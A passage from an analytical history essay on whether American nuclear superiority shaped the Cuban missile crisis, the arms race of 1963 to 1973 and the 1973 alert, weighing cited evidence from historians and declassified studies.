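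How much the deployment changed the balance depends on what one counts. The table below compares the number of missiles the Soviet Union could have fired at the United States in a single salvo with the total number of Soviet warheads that could reach the country. It assumes that every missile was ready and, in the last case, that the R-14s had arrived.

| | Missiles in a first salvo | All warheads able to reach the United States |
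|---|---|---|
| From the Soviet Union only | 42 | about 310 |
| With the 24 R-12 launchers | 66 (up 57%) | about 350 (up 12%) |
| With all 40 planned launchers | 82 (up 95%) | about 370 (up 19%) |

The missiles in Cuba would have reduced the American lead in total warheads only from about 11 to 1 to about 9 to 1, but they would have almost doubled the Soviet first salvo. On 27 October the State Department analyst Raymond Garthoff estimated this increase at more than 40% (*Memorandum prepared by Raymond Garthoff, October 27*). He assumed that the Soviet Union already had 75 ICBM launchers, which was too high, so he underestimated the relative importance of the missiles in Cuba.

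The missiles were also well placed for a surprise attack. An R-12 would have taken about 13 minutes to reach Washington, and American early-warning radars did not cover that direction. The R-12s could reach 38% of the B-52 bomber bases, and the R-14s could have reached all of them. The missiles would have been much less useful for retaliation, because they stood in the open and ordinary rifle fire could have disabled them.

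Even the full deployment would not have taken away the United States' assured ability to retaliate. During the crisis, about 60 B-52s were in the air at any time, each carrying two or four hydrogen bombs, and seven submarines at sea carried 112 missiles. The Soviet Union could not have destroyed those weapons from Cuba.

### What Kennedy's advisers said

Kennedy secretly recorded the meetings. According to the transcript in the University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, Bundy asked that evening how much the missiles changed the strategic balance. McNamara replied that the Joint Chiefs had said "Substantially", but his own view was "Not at all." Taylor, who had become chairman of the Joint Chiefs that month, called the weapons "just a few more missiles" aimed at the United States, but thought they could become an important addition to a Soviet strike.

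McNamara and the Chiefs could both have been right, because the missiles strengthened a Soviet first strike but left the American ability to retaliate intact. Later that evening, McNamara called the matter "a domestic political problem", since Kennedy had publicly promised to act if Cuba acquired offensive weapons.

Kennedy worried that the missiles would make the Soviet Union look "coequal with us" and that Khrushchev might use them to put pressure on Berlin. He also regretted his September warning against putting such weapons in Cuba, saying, "Last month I should have said that we don't care." Moments later he asked what difference the missiles made, since "they've got enough to blow us up now anyway."

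His advisers then considered how to destroy them. McNamara thought an attack on the missiles alone would need at least 50 to 100 sorties (flights by attacking aircraft). The larger attack that the Chiefs preferred might take 700 to 1,000 sorties a day for five days. An invasion by between 90,000 and more than 150,000 men could follow. But Taylor warned, "We'll never get it all, Mr. President."

If an air attack had destroyed 95% of the 24 launchers, about one would have survived on average. Norris estimates that a single one-megaton explosion in or near a large American city would have killed hundreds of thousands of people. McNamara thought military action would be too dangerous once the missiles were ready, and Kennedy called an attack at that stage "too much of a gamble". The United States had about 3,500 usable warheads, but in the case that worried its leaders most, they were afraid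 to bomb two dozen missiles a short flight from its coast.

The Chiefs were less afraid. They favoured an attack whether or not the missiles were ready, because they assumed the Soviet Union would not start a nuclear war. Their confidence supports the view that superiority makes a country bolder, but Kennedy did not take their advice.

On 27 October, American intelligence believed that 20 of the 24 R-12 launchers were ready. The commander of the Soviet missile troops in Cuba later said that only six to eight had been ready by the next day. Kennedy may therefore have overestimated the threat from the R-12s, but an invasion would have been far more dangerous than he knew.

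### The conventional advantage around Cuba

The United States could fly hundreds of sorties a day over Cuba from bases in the south-eastern states, and its navy controlled the surrounding sea. Soviet reinforcements would have had to cross the Atlantic. *DOD/ISA draft paper, November 14*, which the Defense Department wrote soon afterwards and the State Department published, described the American position as "great local superiority backed by nuclear superiority".

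American forces would probably have won a conventional battle, but they would have faced about 42,000 Soviet troops, four times as many as American intelligence had estimated. They would have come within range of the cruise missiles and Luna rockets. Most American officers thought they could take the island without nuclear weapons and did not know that the defenders had any. FAS's *Cuban Missile Crisis* concludes that an invasion would most likely have led to Soviet nuclear attacks on the landing beaches and on the American base at Guantánamo.

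That is plausible but not certain. Norris describes conflicting evidence about whether the Soviet commander ever had permission to use his short-range weapons without asking Moscow. By 23 October he did need Moscow's approval, but apparently no physical locks would have stopped his men from firing without it.

In public, Kennedy used the nuclear threat mainly for deterrence. He said on 22 October that the United States would answer any missile fired from Cuba with a full retaliatory attack on the Soviet Union. For compellence, he relied on the blockade and visible preparations to attack Cuba. The nuclear threat was meant to stop Khrushchev from using nuclear weapons to resist that pressure.

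On 24 October, General Power of Strategic Air Command put his forces on the highest alert short of war, then sent them an uncoded radio message so that the Soviet Union would hear how ready they were. He did this on his own initiative, so it is poor evidence of how Kennedy wanted to use the American lead.

### The missiles in Turkey

The United States had 15 Jupiter missiles in Turkey, each with a warhead of about 1.4 megatons. They could reach Soviet territory but, like the missiles in Cuba, stood in the open and were easy to destroy. On 16 October Kennedy compared the Soviet deployment in Cuba to the United States suddenly putting large numbers of such missiles in Turkey, which he said would be dangerous, and Bundy answered, "Well, we did, Mr. President."

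Some of Kennedy's advisers thought from the first week that he might have to give up American missiles abroad. According to minutes held by the JFK Library, one participant in a meeting on 20 October said that the United States would have to offer something in return for the removal of the missiles in Cuba, and might have to withdraw its own from Turkey and Italy.

On 26 October Khrushchev wrote privately to Kennedy about the danger of war. The next day he publicly asked the United States to remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy told his advisers that a rational outsider would consider this "a very fair trade". Bundy objected that other allies would conclude the United States would give up their defence to protect itself.

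Kennedy made the concession privately. That evening his brother Robert, the Attorney General, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the missiles would leave Turkey but that the promise had to remain secret. Kennedy also offered a public assurance that the United States would not invade Cuba. Khrushchev accepted the next day, and the last Jupiter in Turkey came down in April 1963.

Only a few American officials knew about the promise. Kennedy did not even tell his vice president, Lyndon Johnson, who later ran the war in Vietnam believing that firmness alone had worked in Cuba. Bundy eventually admitted, "We misled our colleagues, our countrymen, our successors, and our allies".

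The secret trade shows that Khrushchev did not simply give in, but it barely weakened the American military. The Jupiter missiles in Turkey carried 15 of about 3,500 usable American warheads, and the submarine *Sam Houston*, with 16 missiles, visited Turkey in April 1963 to reassure its government. American superiority may have helped to settle the crisis in the limited sense that the United States had so many other weapons that it could easily give up the Jupiters.

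### The case that superiority decided the outcome

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig makes this case in *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018). According to Michael Krepon's review for the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, Kroenig sees nuclear crises as a substitute for war, in which each government raises the risk of a nuclear exchange until one gives way. The government with the stronger arsenal expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can accept more risk.

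A simple version of the argument uses two quantities. Let *V* be what a government would lose by giving way, and *C* what it would lose in a nuclear war. It should stand firm only while the chance of war stays below

*V* / *C*.

If both sides care equally about the dispute, but a war would harm one of them five times as much, the other can accept five times the risk of war. On this account, the United States won because a war would have harmed it less than the Soviet Union (its *C* was lower).

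Douglas Dillon, the Secretary of the Treasury, said that American nuclear preponderance was "what made the Russians back off". Nitze later credited both nuclear superiority and the conventional advantage around Cuba. Taylor recalled being confident of the outcome throughout. These men had attended the meetings, but they could not know what Khrushchev was thinking, and Dillon did not know about the Turkey trade when the crisis ended.

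The record of the first day gives their view limited support. Kennedy's advisers brought up the Soviet shortage of ICBMs mainly to explain why Khrushchev had sent missiles to Cuba. None of them argued that the United States could safely attack because it would suffer less in a nuclear war. The Chiefs' willingness to attack fits Kroenig's theory better, although the Chiefs were relying on the Soviet Union not to start a nuclear war.

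Critics also dispute whether the difference in *C* mattered. Kaysen estimated that even a few megatons on American cities could kill millions of people. If an American first strike had destroyed 95% of the Soviet warheads in October 1962, about 16 would have been left. Not all of those would have reached their targets, but a president might have thought that removing the missiles did not justify even two or three explosions. The Soviet Union would still have suffered far more, and a president willing to accept millions of American deaths might have counted that as an advantage, but nothing in Kennedy's behaviour suggests that he was willing to accept them.

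### The case that it did not

McNamara, Bundy and four other former advisers wrote in *Time* in 1982 that the crisis had shown how little nuclear superiority mattered when the other side could still retaliate. They thought conventional strength had been much more important. By then McNamara and Bundy wanted the United States to rely less on nuclear weapons, while Nitze had spent years calling for stronger nuclear forces, so each side remembered the crisis in a way that supported its later arguments.

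Kroenig objects that most of the statements denying the importance of the nuclear balance came well after the crisis. McNamara said "Not at all" during the crisis, but he was talking about the missiles in Cuba, not the overall American lead. His answer could even support the argument that the lead was so large that 40 more Soviet launchers could not threaten it.

In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, a Stimson Center report, Preble and Ruiz (2026) rely mostly on what Kennedy said and did. They point to his fear of escalation, his resistance to the military options and his secret concession. They also quote him telling McNamara afterwards that the missiles in Cuba alone "would have been a substantial deterrent to me". This is strong evidence that US nuclear superiority did not make him feel safe.

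They are less careful with Kennedy's remark on 16 October that the Soviet Union already had enough to "blow us up". They present it as an answer to whether the United States could destroy the missiles before launch, but in the transcript Kennedy is explaining why the missiles matter politically even if they add little militarily. The remark still shows that he thought the United States was already vulnerable, but he was not assessing what American superiority could achieve.

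A bigger weakness in their argument is that it concentrates on Kennedy, when the United States was trying to make Khrushchev withdraw. Khrushchev could have been frightened by American nuclear superiority even if Kennedy thought it was useless. Preble and Ruiz concede that the crisis may have been a case of successful nuclear coercion, but think it equally plausible that the Soviet plan would have collapsed anyway.

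Their argument about accidents is stronger. On 27 October, American ships dropped depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. By their account, its captain thought war had begun and ordered the crew to fire a nuclear torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, a more senior officer who happened to be on board, refused to agree. Witnesses differ on how close the submarine came to firing. Kennedy did not know that it had a nuclear weapon, and a larger American arsenal could not have protected him from a decision made by a frightened captain out of contact with Moscow.

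### What is known of Khrushchev's reasons

Khrushchev left several clues, none of them conclusive, about whether having fewer nuclear weapons influenced him. In his letter of 26 October, he wrote that neither leader could stop a war once it broke out, and that he had seen two wars roll through cities and villages. He did not write that the Soviet Union would lose because it had fewer weapons, but he had good reason not to admit that to Kennedy, so the omission proves little.

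After agreeing to withdraw the missiles, Khrushchev wrote a note on a letter to Fidel Castro, claiming that the operation had achieved its goal because the United States had promised not to invade Cuba. Protecting Cuba probably was one of his aims. But he also had an obvious motive to describe a retreat as a success, and he would hardly have needed missiles that could reach most of the United States to defend the island against an invasion.

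The order of events suggests that Khrushchev became cautious early. On 23 October, soon after Kennedy's speech, he ordered some of his ships to turn back. Norris notes that two of the most important ships were more than 500 nautical miles from the blockade line on 24 October, when they are famously said to have stopped just short of it. Power raised the alert to its highest level only that day, so his signal cannot have caused the first retreat. However, American forces had already gone on alert, at a lower level, during Kennedy's speech, and Khrushchev had known about the nuclear balance for years.

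At the time, American officials thought Khrushchev felt outmatched. Garthoff analyzed the offer to trade missiles and wrote that Khrushchev "now recognizes that his position is weak"; his colleague passed on the analysis in *Memorandum from Kitchen to Nitze, October 27*. Garthoff did not have access to Khrushchev's deliberations. A CIA (1964) staff study later warned that on almost every question about Soviet motives and calculations, "two or more opinions are possible".

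Some of the Soviet withdrawal had little to do with American threats. The United States did not know that there were short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba, and for about ten days after 28 October the Soviet government still planned to leave them there. Khrushchev changed his mind largely because he had come to distrust Castro, who had seemed willing to risk a nuclear war. A ship took the weapons home on 1 December.

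The best argument for the importance of nuclear superiority concerns Berlin, where Khrushchev had the stronger conventional forces. Kennedy's advisers thought Khrushchev would almost certainly respond to an attack on Cuba with military action somewhere, and they feared most for Berlin. He could have answered the American blockade of Cuba by blockading Berlin, but he didn't. American strength in the Caribbean cannot explain why he held back in Berlin. Fear of American nuclear superiority could explain it, but he might also have feared nuclear war enough to hold back even if the two arsenals had been equal.

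### Three advantages and one outcome

During the crisis, the United States had more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, stronger conventional forces near Cuba, and probably more at stake. Cuba is about 90 miles from Florida, and Kennedy had publicly committed himself to keeping offensive Soviet missiles out. The Soviet Union cared about its new ally, but losing its missiles there would leave its own territory no less secure than it had been that spring, before the missiles arrived.

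Any one of these three advantages, or any combination of them, could have decided the crisis, so there are seven possible explanations for the same result. In the expression *V* / *C*, a government will accept more risk if it cares more about the dispute (a higher *V*) or expects a war to do it less harm (a lower *C*). Kennedy's firmness could therefore reflect a high *V*, a low *C*, or both. Conventional superiority helped in a different way, by leaving Khrushchev to choose between giving way and taking the next dangerous step.

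A better test would change one advantage and keep the others the same. The Berlin crisis of 1961 comes fairly close, because the United States had a similar nuclear lead but weaker local forces. Kennedy did not try to make Khrushchev take down the wall, but a year later he got the missiles out of Cuba. The comparison suggests that nuclear superiority was not enough to compel the Soviet Union without local strength. However, the stakes also differed, since Kennedy could accept the wall more easily than missiles in Cuba.

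The two results are also hard to score. Statistical studies usually count Cuba as an American victory, but Castro stayed in power and the United States removed its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. If Khrushchev mainly wanted to improve the nuclear balance, he failed, because the United States could replace the Jupiters, while he could not replace the launchers in Cuba until he had more ICBMs. If he mainly wanted to protect Castro, he got much of what he wanted, even though the United States had about 11 times as many usable warheads.

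## How American superiority ended, 1963 to 1973

At the end of 1963 the United States had six times as many bombers and long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, and six times as many strategic warheads. Ten years later the Soviet Union had more bombers and missiles, though still less than a third as many strategic warheads. The United States lost its lead in bombers and missiles because the Soviet Union built missiles quickly and the United States stopped adding to its own. By then American leaders had largely given up the idea that a bigger lead would protect the country in a nuclear war.

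### The study of September 1963

The Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a small, secret staff under the National Security Council, estimated in most years what a nuclear war would do to the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1962 it imagined a war in Vietnam that grew into a general war in 1965, and it found that "the net balance" would favour the United States whichever side struck first. According to the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014), Kennedy heard a much gloomier briefing from the staff's director, Air Force General Leon Johnson, on 12 September 1963.

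The Net Evaluation Subcommittee's *Oral Report* (1963) covers simulated wars beginning on 1 July of each year from 1964 to 1968, some started by the United States and some by the Soviet Union. In these scenarios, both sides had been on high alert for days, and the United States knew the location of at least 90% of Soviet ICBM sites. Neither side fired its missiles until an enemy weapon had exploded on its territory. The results for 1964 follow.

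| | Soviet Union strikes first | United States strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet weapons delivered | 409 | 108 |
| Soviet megatons delivered | 2,584 | 662 |
| American deaths | 93 million | 63 million |
| Soviet deaths | about 140 million | about 140 million |

A US first strike would have stopped about three-quarters of the Soviet weapons from reaching the United States, but it would have saved only a third of the Americans who would otherwise have died. The Soviet Union would have aimed its surviving weapons at cities, and a hundred large bombs were enough to hit most of the big cities. Even after a US first strike, 63 million Americans would have died, about a third of the population.

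The staff then asked whether a much greater effort could change the result. For a war in 1968, it assumed that the United States had enough missiles to destroy 99% of the known unprotected Soviet missiles and 98% of those in hardened sites. It also assumed air defences that stopped 95% of Soviet bombs, missile defences around 23 cities, and blast shelters for 34 million people. In this hypothetical war, 106 Soviet weapons still got through and killed 51 million Americans. Submarines delivered 29% of the explosive power, and a larger share came from ICBMs that the Americans had not located well enough or had failed to destroy.

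These figures assume a war that grows out of a crisis. A surprise attack in calm times, when few Soviet crews were ready, might have destroyed more. The imagined American attack also hit Soviet cities, so Soviet leaders had no reason to spare American cities, as Kaysen had hoped in 1961 that they might. But the staff counted only effects it could assess. The Atomic Energy Commission had told it that the combined effects of radiation, burns, hunger and poor sanitation needed more study, so the long-term toll could have been higher.

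General Johnson told Kennedy that there was "no way, no matter what we do, to avoid unacceptable damage" (quoted in National Security Archive, 2018). Kennedy concluded that the two countries had reached a nuclear stalemate and that striking first no longer offered an advantage. Johnson thought this made nuclear war impossible as long as rational men ran both governments. Secretary of State Dean Rusk worried that if each side believed the other would never use nuclear weapons, one of them might be tempted to push the other too far.

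The staff's conclusions had changed much more in a year than the military balance had. In 1963 the staff still expected the United States to have more forces left than the Soviet Union after every exchange. But in 1962 it had emphasised which side would come out ahead, and in 1963 it emphasised whether either side could avoid very severe damage. The United States was still ahead, but its sixfold lead was not enough to prevent such damage, and the staff thought the weapons then planned would not change that.

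### Assured destruction and the limit on missiles

McNamara had reached a similar view for different reasons. In 1962 he had announced that in a war the United States would attack Soviet forces first and try to spare cities. Njolstad gives several reasons why McNamara lost faith in this plan. Nothing in Soviet forces or doctrine suggested that Moscow would fight the same way. The Soviet Union could protect a missile in an underground silo for less than the United States had to spend to threaten it. European allies feared that the Americans were looking for a way to avoid defending them. The Air Force used the plan to justify repeated requests for weapons, since every new Soviet missile was a new target.

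McNamara needed a rule for deciding when to stop, and chose *assured destruction*, which turned assured retaliation into a standard for buying weapons. *Comments on Department of Defense Draft Memorandum* (1963), dated 31 August, less than two weeks before Kennedy's briefing, contains an early definition. It says that American forces should be able, even on pessimistic assumptions, to destroy enough of Soviet industry and kill enough of the population to make a deliberate Soviet first strike irrational. McNamara later defined "enough" as a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of industry. He had no way of knowing whether this was what it took to deter Soviet leaders, and at other times the Pentagon used 30% of the population.

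The choice of percentage mattered fairly little, because the damage levelled off as warheads were added. Alain Enthoven, who ran McNamara's office of systems analysis, later published its estimates. Two hundred one-megaton warheads would kill about 21% of the Soviet population and destroy 72% of its industry. With 400 warheads the figures were 30% and 76%, and with 800 they were 39% and 77%. Several hundred warheads that were certain to arrive would therefore be enough, and the United States already had several thousand.

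McNamara held the Minuteman force to 1,000 missiles, a level it reached on 21 April 1967. With 54 older Titan IIs and 656 missiles on 41 submarines, the United States then had 1,710 long-range missiles, and it added no more launchers for the rest of the period. It also cut its bomber force from 1,055 aircraft at the end of 1963 to 399 six years later, as it retired the B-47s.

McNamara used assured destruction to limit how many missiles he bought, but the military went on aiming most of them at Soviet weapons. Njolstad finds that American war plans stayed much the same from 1962 until the mid-1970s, and that in 1968 only 7% of American ICBMs were aimed at cities and industry. The guidance for the 1964 plan made Soviet nuclear forces the top-priority targets and required planners to reach a 95% chance of severely damaging the most important of them. The plan also kept two options for attacking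 first if a Soviet attack seemed imminent.

### The Soviet build-up

In 1965 the Soviet Union had about 220 second-generation ICBMs. Norris and Cochran estimate that 142 of them were at unprotected sites, where a bomb that missed by miles could still wreck them. The next generation, which went into silos, consisted of the SS-9, a very large missile, and the SS-11, a smaller one that was cheap to build and could be produced in great numbers. From 1966 the Soviet Union added these missiles faster than the United States had expected. These are the year-end counts by Norris and colleagues.

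| End of year | US ICBMs | Soviet ICBMs (estimate) | US submarine missiles | Soviet submarine missiles (estimate) | All US delivery vehicles | All Soviet delivery vehicles (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 597 | 80 | 160 | 72 | 1,812 | 302 |
| 1964 | 907 | 180 | 320 | 72 | 2,012 | 425 |
| 1965 | 854 | 225 | 384 | 75 | 1,888 | 463 |
| 1966 | 1,004 | 333 | 560 | 78 | 2,139 | 570 |
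| 1967 | 1,054 | 701 | 656 | 87 | 2,268 | 947 |
| 1968 | 1,054 | 909 | 656 | 138 | 2,191 | 1,206 |
| 1969 | 1,054 | 1,053 | 656 | 221 | 2,109 | 1,431 |
| 1970 | 1,054 | 1,361 | 656 | 317 | 2,100 | 1,835 |
| 1971 | 1,054 | 1,511 | 656 | 407 | 2,087 | 2,075 |
| 1972 | 1,054 | 1,547 | 656 | 503 | 2,167 | 2,207 |
| 1973 | 1,054 | 1,587 | 656 | 595 | 2,133 | 2,339 |

The Soviet Union added 368 ICBMs in 1967 alone. Its submarine force grew later, after a new class of submarines, each carrying 16 missiles, entered service near the end of the decade.

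The programme behind the Soviet missile build-up began before the Cuban missile crisis, so the humiliation over Cuba, a common explanation, can't have started it. The Soviet government approved development of the SS-9 in April 1962, six months before the crisis, and of the SS-11 in March 1963. The Soviet Union had been far behind for years, the Americans had said so publicly since Gilpatric's speech, and the first Soviet ICBM had been too clumsy to build in quantity. Better missiles were bound to take until the middle of the decade. The crisis probably did strengthen the case for building more of them. Soon afterwards Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, reportedly told the American negotiator John McCloy that the United States would never be able to do that to the Soviet Union again.

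American officials overestimated Soviet missile numbers before 1961 and underestimated them in the mid-1960s. In an April 1965 interview, McNamara said there was no sign that the Soviet Union was trying to match the size of the American nuclear force. By the end of 1970, the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. McNamara might have kept his limit even with a better forecast, because his argument for it did not depend on the Soviet Union staying behind. If the United States had kept adding about 350 ICBMs a year, as it did between 1962 and 1964, it would have held its numerical lead for longer but, judging by the 1963 study, would still have lost tens of millions of people in a war.

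The date of parity depends on how parity is defined. The two countries were level in ICBMs at the end of 1969 and in all delivery vehicles about two years later, while the American lead in missiles on submarines lasted until 1974. If parity means that each side could expect to do unacceptable damage to the other even after being attacked, Kennedy had in effect conceded it by September 1963.

These measures clearly diverged in the autumn of 1967. According to the Pentagon, the United States had 4,500 strategic warheads on 1 October and the Soviet Union had 1,000. These public figures are lower than the independent estimates, but by either count the United States had several times as many. In mid-September McNamara had told an audience in San Francisco that this superiority was of limited significance, because neither country could attack the other without being destroyed in return.

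### Launchers for Moscow, warheads for Washington

Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, signed the first agreements of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) in Moscow on 26 May 1972. One of them froze the number of missile launchers for five years, counting those still under construction.

| Launchers allowed | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 1,054 | 1,618 |
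| Missiles on submarines | 656, or up to 710 in exchange for old ICBMs | 740, or up to 950 in exchange for older missiles |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |

The Soviet Union could thus have 38% more missile launchers than the United States. Senator Henry Jackson thought this dangerous, and Congress passed his amendment asking that no later treaty leave the United States with lower limits. Nixon had given up little in practice, because the United States had no plans to build more launchers during the agreement's five years, while the Soviet Union had been adding more than 200 a year. The agreement also left out bombers, of which the United States had almost three times as many, and the American aircraft in Europe that could reach Soviet territory.

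Above all, it did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. The first Minuteman III, with up to three separately aimed warheads, had gone on alert in August 1970, and the first submarine with Poseidon missiles, which usually carried ten warheads each, had gone to sea in March 1971. Between the end of 1970 and the end of 1973, the number of American warheads on submarines rose from 656 to 3,536 with no added launchers. The American advantage in strategic warheads had shrunk to about 2.2 to 1 in 1970. By the end of 1973 it was back to 3.3 to 1, even though the Soviet Union had more launchers.

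Multiple warheads made the number of launchers a poor measure of strength and made striking first more attractive. If each side has 1,000 silos and one warhead per missile, an attacker must use at least one missile to destroy one. With three warheads per missile, the attacker can aim a warhead at every enemy silo using 334 missiles and keep the other 666. American officials had justified multiple warheads partly as a way to overwhelm a Soviet missile defence. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a second agreement reached in SALT I, removed most of that justification by limiting each country to two defended sites with 100 interceptors each, but the United States kept putting multiple warheads on its missiles.

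In 1963 the Net Evaluation Subcommittee had thought that an effective nationwide missile defence would change the outcome of a war more than any other military development. The United States and the Soviet Union had now agreed not to build one. In the staff's tests, a partial defence had given little protection. The Soviet Union could get around the defences of 23 cities by exploding 136 ten-megaton warheads on the ground outside the defended areas, and the fallout would kill 47 million people in those cities. Fallout shelters would have saved 30 million of them, but many others would have died elsewhere in the country.

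The American lead in multiple warheads did not last, because the Soviet Union began deploying its own in the mid-1970s, on larger missiles that could carry more warheads. Norris and colleagues estimate that it passed the United States in ICBM warheads in 1977, by 2,363 to 2,144. Henry Kissinger, who had directed the SALT negotiations as Nixon's national security adviser, told reporters in December 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world of multiple warheads would be like.

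### The contest after parity

If each side was sure it could retaliate, neither had much reason to spend money on finding and destroying the other's weapons. Both continued to do so. The American effort went mainly into accuracy, which matters more than explosive power against a silo. Missile engineers measure accuracy by the *circular error probable* (CEP), the radius of a circle inside which half the warheads will land. If a warhead destroys a silo when it lands within a distance *R*, its chance of success is roughly

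1 − 0.5^((*R*/CEP)²).

The National Security Archive gives a CEP of 1.1 nautical miles for the Minuteman I and about 0.3 for the Minuteman II, which entered service in 1966. If *R* is also 0.3 nautical miles, the older missile has a 5% chance of destroying the silo and the newer one has a 50% chance. An attacker would need 13 or 14 of the older missiles to match one newer missile, so a country could greatly improve its first strike without adding launchers. In 1969 even the smallest option in the American war plan, a pre-emptive attack on Soviet nuclear forces, called for about 1,750 weapons.

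Accuracy was no help against submarines, which most people considered the safest way to keep weapons for retaliation. But in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), Austin Long and Brendan Green argue that the United States became much better at tracking submarines and mobile missiles, during and after the Cold War, than most scholars had recognised. According to Preble and Ruiz, who oppose the pursuit of superiority, Long and Green hold that retaliatory forces are more vulnerable than people assume and that competing for the ability to destroy them is rational.

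Soviet submarines of the period were noisy, and to reach their patrol areas off the American coast they had to pass lines of microphones that the US Navy had laid on the seabed. In 1969 the American submarine *Lapon* followed one of the new Soviet missile submarines undetected for 47 days. With only 15 to 20% of its missile submarines at sea, the Soviet Union would have had roughly 90 to 120 missiles on patrol at the end of 1973. If the US Navy had sunk four-fifths of those submarines before they could fire, about 20 missiles would have been left.

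The Soviet Union behaved as if it took the danger to its submarines seriously. It learned a good deal about how the United States tracked them from John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who began selling it secrets in the late 1960s. In the following years it built quieter submarines and armed them with longer-range missiles, which they could fire from waters near home, where the Soviet navy could protect them.

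This evidence is good reason to doubt that Soviet retaliation was ever completely assured, but it is much weaker evidence that the United States could have prevented it. Following one submarine for weeks is much easier than sinking all of them within minutes of one another while also destroying a thousand silos, whose crews might fire on warning. The Soviet Union was also building more weapons as the United States became able to destroy a larger share of them. An attack that destroyed 98% of its estimated 2,339 delivery vehicles in 1973 would have left 47, some of them with large warheads. In the 1963 study, about a hundred weapons were enough to kill 63 million Americans.

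Long and Green's argument also applies unevenly to the two countries. The Soviet Union had no comparable way to find American submarines, about 60% of which were at sea, so American retaliation was closer to certain than Soviet retaliation. After 1969 the United States could still be more confident than the Soviet Union of its ability to retaliate, but no president could know how large that advantage was without starting a war.

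### The alert of October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. The United States and the Soviet Union, which were arming opposite sides, arranged a ceasefire on 22 October, but Israeli forces kept advancing and surrounded an Egyptian army near the Suez Canal. On the evening of 24 October Brezhnev wrote to Nixon proposing that Soviet and American troops enforce the ceasefire together. If the United States refused, he wrote, the Soviet Union would have to consider acting alone. American intelligence had already noticed that Soviet airborne divisions were on alert and that Soviet transport aircraft had stopped carrying arms to the Arab countries, perhaps so that they could carry soldiers instead.

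Kissinger, by then Secretary of State as well as national security adviser, met the Secretary of Defense, the head of the CIA and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs in the White House that night. Nixon, who was in the middle of the Watergate scandal, did not attend. Shortly before midnight the group put American forces around the world on DEFCON 3, the middle of five levels of readiness and one below the level that Strategic Air Command had reached during the Cuban missile crisis. It also recalled B-52s from Guam, alerted an airborne division and sent another aircraft carrier towards the eastern Mediterranean. The group wanted Soviet intelligence to notice these moves before Brezhnev received a reply. The reply went out in Nixon's name early the next morning. It rejected Soviet intervention and warned of "incalculable consequences", but made no explicit nuclear threat.

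Preble and Ruiz attribute the alert to a CIA report, which later research found to be wrong, that Soviet nuclear weapons were on their way to Egypt. Such a report did exist, but in their accounts of the meeting, the participants give far more weight to Brezhnev's letter and the Soviet airborne divisions.

The crisis eased within a day. On 25 October the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, dropped his request for American and Soviet troops, and the United Nations Security Council voted for a peacekeeping force without either. Brezhnev sent about 70 observers. Kroenig counts this as a success for nuclear superiority. By his account, the United States had nearly twice as many warheads, deterred Soviet intervention and persuaded Israel to observe the ceasefire.

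The claim about Israel is the weaker part. Kissinger used Israel's dependence on American arms, not a nuclear threat, to make the Israelis let supplies through to the trapped Egyptians. Sadat also had a reason to change course that was unrelated to nuclear weapons. A message in Nixon's name had told him that American peace efforts, including a visit by Kissinger to Cairo, could not go ahead if Soviet troops arrived.

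Whether the alert deterred the Soviet Union depends on whether Soviet leaders were about to send troops. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who helped to draft papers for the leadership that month, wrote that the Politburo had made no such decision and that the alert puzzled its members. Some wanted to respond by mobilising. Brezhnev preferred to ignore the alert, and Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin said it made no sense to fight the United States over Egypt and Syria. This is one man's account, published two decades later, and the Soviet airborne divisions were on alert. The leaders may have been keeping open the option of sending troops, in which case the American alert would have given them another reason not to.

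Preble and Ruiz also argue that Brezhnev's doctrine of intervention covered only socialist countries and so did not apply to Egypt. This is not very persuasive, because the Soviet Union had sent thousands of air defence troops to Egypt in 1970 without needing the doctrine. They argue more persuasively that both governments had enough diplomatic and conventional military reasons for caution to explain what they did.

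The alert is an imperfect test of what a nuclear lead is worth under parity, because parity held only by some measures. The Soviet Union had more delivery vehicles, and both countries expected to suffer terribly in a war, but the United States still had more than three times as many strategic warheads. It no longer had the local advantage it had around Cuba, since the Soviet fleet in the Mediterranean had grown to more than 90 ships, against about 60 American ones. American leaders still sent a nuclear signal, ten years after Kennedy had concluded that a first strike offered no advantage. They could use the fear of nuclear war without believing they could win one. Brezhnev shared that fear and, although he had more delivery vehicles, did not raise his own forces' alert in reply.

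## The Soviet Union and China in 1969

The Soviet Union was the weaker nuclear power in most of its confrontations with the United States, but it was far stronger than China, which tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. Soviet and Chinese troops fought over a river island in March 1969, and over the next six months Soviet officials hinted that they might destroy China's nuclear sites. American officials had considered doing the same before China's first test.

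### The American debate of 1963 and 1964

Kennedy put great effort into learning about the Chinese nuclear programme. Burr and Richelson, in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, describe U-2 flights, satellite photography and even talks with the Soviet Union about joint action. In July 1963 Kennedy told Averell Harriman, who was negotiating a nuclear test ban in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy meant military action, but some people around him were considering it. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) reproduces a diary entry by Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, about a White House meeting in June 1963. The government left the passage about an "accidental drop" out of its published record of the meeting.

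Khrushchev did not take up Harriman's suggestion. He had quarrelled with Mao Zedong, the Chinese leader, and stopped helping China build a bomb, but he would go no further than signing the test ban.

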